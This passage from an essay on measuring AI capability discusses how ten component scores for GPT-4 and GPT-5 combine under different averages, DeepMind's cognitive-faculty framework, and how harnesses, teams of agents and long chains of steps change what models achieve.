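The zeros for storage matter most for a job like running a shop. Neither model could keep what it learned in one conversation and use it in the next. Users get round this by putting everything the model might need into its context window, the text it can consult while it works. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". A shopkeeper who forgot everything overnight could manage for a week by rereading the shop's diary each morning, but after a year there would be too much to read before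 opening time. A model that often invents facts can also look them up with a search engine. This helps with questions about Napoleon, but not with what a particular customer asked for last month.

A component that can replace another on short tasks may fail on long ones. For example, a customer who visited the shop once might not notice anything wrong.

### Ten numbers into one

Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total of 57, which is an ordinary average. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its horsepower. They note that a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired because it stored no memories.

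Fourati recalculated the totals with stricter averages from the family described earlier, in which strong parts make up less and less for weak ones.

| How the ten scores combine | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 58% |
| Halfway to the geometric mean | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the whole range of rules | 7% | 24% |

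Fourati's mean for GPT-5 is a point higher than the published total. A single zero would make the whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, which is why the 16% isn't zero. With ten abilities, making that number a thousand times bigger roughly doubles GPT-5's geometric mean, and making it a thousand times smaller halves it. The 24% in the last row therefore depends partly on Fourati's choice of that number, not only on GPT-5's scores.

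He also simulated a successor that scores 30% on storing memories and is otherwise unchanged. The arithmetic mean rises by only three points, but the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55% by his formula.

Fourati considers 24% a better estimate of GPT-5's capability than 58%, because versions of GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. GPT-4's total of 7% was likewise close to its 6% score on another hard reasoning test. This is weak evidence, because the people who write a test decide how hard it is, and an easier one would have given a score close to 58%. Nobody obtained any of these totals by giving the model a long job and comparing its performance with a person's.

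Google DeepMind's framework has a similar gap, which its designers acknowledge. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides the mind into eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which need several of the others at once. The designers would give people and machines the same unpublished tasks and report the percentage of people each machine beats.

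The profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above the human median in all ten faculties would probably perform well in many real-world situations, while one with a serious weakness would probably struggle in some. This is close to the claim that human-level parts give a human-level mind, but they add that researchers still have to test how the faculties relate to real-world performance. Many of the tests don't exist yet. Google's blog post *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

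A machine at the median in all ten faculties would also be unusual. If each faculty follows a bell curve and any two correlate at 0.5 across people, only about one adult in eleven is above the median in all ten. Most people make up for weak faculties with strong ones, or choose work that suits them, so a machine with ten median scores might do better than the median person at a job that needs all ten.

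### The same score for different reasons

Newer totals on the ten-part test are hard to find. The web page Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the test gives only the GPT-4 and GPT-5 scores, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) relies on the same 2025 table. But researchers have retested some individual abilities.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave ten models from 2025 three tests that psychologists use on people. In the first, the player has to find the missing piece of a pattern. In the second, the player looks for tokens hidden in boxes and has to avoid reopening boxes that can't contain one. In the third, the player sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. The human comparison was small, with nine people for the text version of the pattern test and eleven for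 the other two tests.

On text, the best models matched or beat people on all three tests. On pictures they did worse, although people found the pictured patterns easier than the written ones. The box test shows the difference well. Its score is

$$S = \frac{\text{tokens found}}{\text{tokens hidden}} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{avoidable mistakes}}{\text{valid guesses}}\right),$$

so a perfect player gets 1. People averaged 0.900 from memory and 0.981 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the record, because they carry nothing over from one move to the next. Several still scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5 went from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added a text description to the pictures, though the text told it nothing that the pictures didn't.

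The models have trouble using a record available to them, whereas people's difficulty is remembering which boxes they have opened. Someone who saw only the text scores would have put both at about the human level and might have concluded that they worked the same way.

GPT-5's trouble with pictures could come from a bad connbetween vision and reasoning, or simply from misreading the pictures. Haznitrama and colleagues tried to tell which by separating basic mistakes, such as naming a box that doesn't exist, from reopening a box that the record shows to be empty. The weaker models made more of the basic mistakes and the better models reopened more empty boxes, which suggests that the better ones usually saw the boxes but lost track of them. However, a model that misreads the picture can also reopen the wrong box, so the results don't fully separate the two explanations.

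*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more general worry that decades of testing people can't establish whether a test measures the same property in a machine.

### When the last part arrives

If a model's abilities improve at different rates, they will not reach the human level at the same time. AI Impacts has argued that when the weakest ability gets there, the others will already be well past it. The table of marks fits this argument, since GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories. Its successors are unlikely to get worse at mathematics as their memory improves.

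A machine like that would probably be transhuman as soon as its last part reached 1, but only because most of its parts already were. It wouldn't be evidence of what a set of parts that all score 1 can do. The argument is a good reason to think that nobody will build the machine in the question by accident. Someone could still build it on purpose by limiting the stronger parts, for example by giving it less time for arithmetic.

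In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel doubt that the word "level" fits artificial intelligence. They call an intelligence "strange" to the degree that its thinking differs from ours. A strange intelligence can be superhuman in one field and hopeless in another, and even within a field it can combine insight with mistakes that few people would make. They expect AI to stay strange, without ever passing through a stage of being humanlike overall.

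Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare an image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle to a person fooled by an optical illusion. Critics often treat such a mistake as proof that the program understands nothing. But people fall for illusions that a machine might easily avoid, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

They also argue that any single number for overall intelligence is arbitrary, because it depends on how someone lists and weights the tasks. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) proves a similar result mathematically. He shows that generality always depends on which tasks we count and how often each one comes up, and that a very small change in the mix can stop a system from counting as general. Suppose the standard is 95% success, and a machine fails only at refunds, which make up 5% of its work. It just meets the standard. If refunds rise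 to 6%, it falls below the standard, even though the machine hasn't changed.

This makes it very hard to say when AI becomes human-level. It is less of a problem for the combining rule, because we can specify the job first. A machine can have a definite $W$ for running a particular shop for a year even if no single number describes its general intelligence.

### One model, two harnesses

A *harness* is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and successive calls. Changing the harness but not the model is the closest equivalent in current AI to changing $A$ but not the $c$'s.

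In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that people can solve. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's own harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's context. Astra also wrote its own software libraries while playing.

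The same model thus went from missing more than a third of the available score to missing a thousandth of it. If Astra's parts were the same both times, the improvement came from how somebody put them together.

But the components may not have been the same. OpenAI's harness helped the model retain useful information, which is what we normally mean by memory, so a memory test might well have produced different scores with each harness. If so, the harness improved a component, and the result shows only that a player with a better memory plays better. Burnell and colleagues describe a similar problem. Crediting the harness's abilities to the model is rather like saying that people become more intelligent when we hand them a calculator. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test the whole system, partly because companies often don't disclose where the model ends and its tools begin. They also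 want the people in the comparison to have the same tools.

People in the box test also improved when they had a record of their moves, cutting their shortfall from perfect performance by about four fifths. A machine with good notes may therefore outperform a person without notes but only match a person who has them.

Forrester notes that Astra's learning "dies with the run". This seems similar to the zero for storing memories in the 2025 table, although Astra wasn't given that test there. Forrester still judged Astra to be "competent AGI", because Forrester's own criteria are learning, collaboration and tool-building. Under the ten-part definition, a system that can't store memories isn't AGI, no matter how well it plays.

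A harness can also add checking. ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop", after programs that have a model draft an answer, then repeatedly test and revise it. This can improve the final answer even if the model's first drafts get no better, as long as the model has some way to recognise a bad one.

### Committees of models

A builder can also run several copies of a model and let them divide the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent, meaning a model that acts through tools, with four kinds of team. It tested 180 combinations of model, team and task, and gave each the same tools and computing budget.

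A team of AI agents with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where the members could work on separate parts of the problem at once. On a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Teams also helped little once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. When agents worked separately without checks on their work, their errors multiplied far more than under a coordinator.

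These results are much like those from human groups. The World Team did well against Kasparov because everyone could see the whole board, and Ought's participants struggled because nobody could see the whole argument. When all the members of an AI team are the same model, differences in talent or character can't explain the results, which leaves the arrangement and the task. No arrangement was best at everything, which is some evidence against there being a single architecture that makes ordinary parts transhuman at every task.

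On the right kind of task, the gain can be enormous. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a fairly small language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes at least

$$2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$$

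moves. A player who gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and never goes back, has less than one chance in $10^{400}$ of getting them all right. The researchers split the job so that each call to the model made a single move. The model saw the current position, the previous move and the strategy. They called it repeatedly for every move until one answer was far enough ahead in the vote, and threw out replies that showed signs of confusion. The system made all the moves without a mistake.

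No person could reliably make a million moves in a row, so at this task the system is superhuman, even though it is built from a component that makes mistakes. It is probably the clearest case of its kind. But the researchers supplied the strategy, every step had one right answer, and each call had all the information it needed for its move. A short ordinary program also solves the puzzle perfectly. Running a shop, by contrast, has no known sequence of right moves, and voting won't help if all the copies misunderstand a customer.

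### Good at the steps, poor at the job

Current systems that do well on short tasks most often disappoint people on long ones. Akshit Sinha and colleagues studied why in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). To test whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can make one, they provided the plan and all the facts. Each model only had to look up a few numbers at each turn and keep a running total.

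Some models that were almost perfect on a single turn became less accurate as a task went on, even though the later steps were no harder. One reason was that their earlier mistakes stayed in their input, and the more mistakes it contained, the more they made. Von Neumann had a similar worry about circuits that remember their errors. Larger models stayed accurate for longer, but their earlier mistakes still led to more mistakes. Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided this effect.

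Sinha and colleagues also drew an encouraging conclusion from the arithmetic of chains. If each step goes right with probability $p$, and nobody corrects mistakes, the number of steps a model can complete half the time is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

$H$ is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%, so a model with the higher accuracy can do jobs about ten times as long.

The philosopher Toby Ord found a similar pattern in results on software tasks. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), he suggested that an agent's chance of failing is roughly constant for each minute the task would take a person. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes. People's success seemed to fall more slowly as tasks got longer, perhaps because people are better at recovering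 from early mistakes. If this pattern holds, the same agent can do better than a person on a ten-minute task but much worse on a ten-hour one.

The 2026 card-sorting results show such failures in more detail. Haznitrama and colleagues found that weaker models working from pictures made most of their errors *after* they had worked out the right rule. They stopped following the rule, or went back to one that they had already seen fail. These errors came from something other than the reasoning that found the rule. Even good models could be erratic. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version of the box test over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Such inconsistency matters in a job like running a shop, which requires competence every day.

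More reasoning doesn't always help. When Haznitrama and colleagues switched reasoning off in models that allow it, scores rose on the written multiple-choice version of the patterns, apparently because long chains of thought gave the models more chances to be misled by wrong options. On the other versions, the effect was mixed. The best way to use a model's reasoning therefore depends on the task, as the best kind of team does.

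AI agents can carry out the steps of a research project and still fail at the project as a whole. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the people who had written the original papers rejected both results.

An agent that can write the code, run the experiments and produce a manuscript seems to have most of the abilities the job needs. One explanation for the poor result is that these abilities didn't work together, so what the agent learned from an experiment never changed its idea of what the paper was about. Another is that it lacked research judgement, the ability to recognise which results are worth attention. Both explanations fit the outcome. The study also covered only two cases, and researchers who have already answered a question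 in their own way may judge other answers harshly. Still, it tested a whole job, which the component profiles don't.

### Trained in one piece

Developers of language models such as GPT-5 train one large network on many tasks, rather than building a memory, a planner and a vision system separately and then connecting them. The abilities and the connections between them form together. This largely avoids the problem of integrating separately built abilities. Kurshan (2023), in *From Pursuit of the Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach*, wrote that this problem remained open, and that such parts might need a complete redesign before they could work together in an AGI.

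"Working memory" and "planning" are therefore names for a model's scores on certain tests, and may not correspond to separate parts inside it. A harness can control what the model reads next and which tools it has, but it can't change how the model's vision connects to its planning. So the harness and team results may understate how much architecture matters, and they certainly don't measure its full effect.

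Models are trained as a whole, which may also explain why their abilities rise together. Haznitrama and colleagues found a single general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, much like the one found in people. Hendrycks and colleagues cite work showing that many abilities correlate strongly with the amount of computing used to train a model. More computing would improve every ability at once. As with people, we can learn little from this pattern about what the parts achieve together.

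The larger obstacle is that no tested model has parts that all score 1. GPT-5's scores ranged from 0 to 1, so when such a model does badly at a long job, the cause may be a missing memory rather than the way its parts work together. When it does well, a superhuman part may have made up for weaker ones. A machine assembled from separately made parts could also be harder to get working than these models, because its parts would not have developed together as those of a neural network or a child do.
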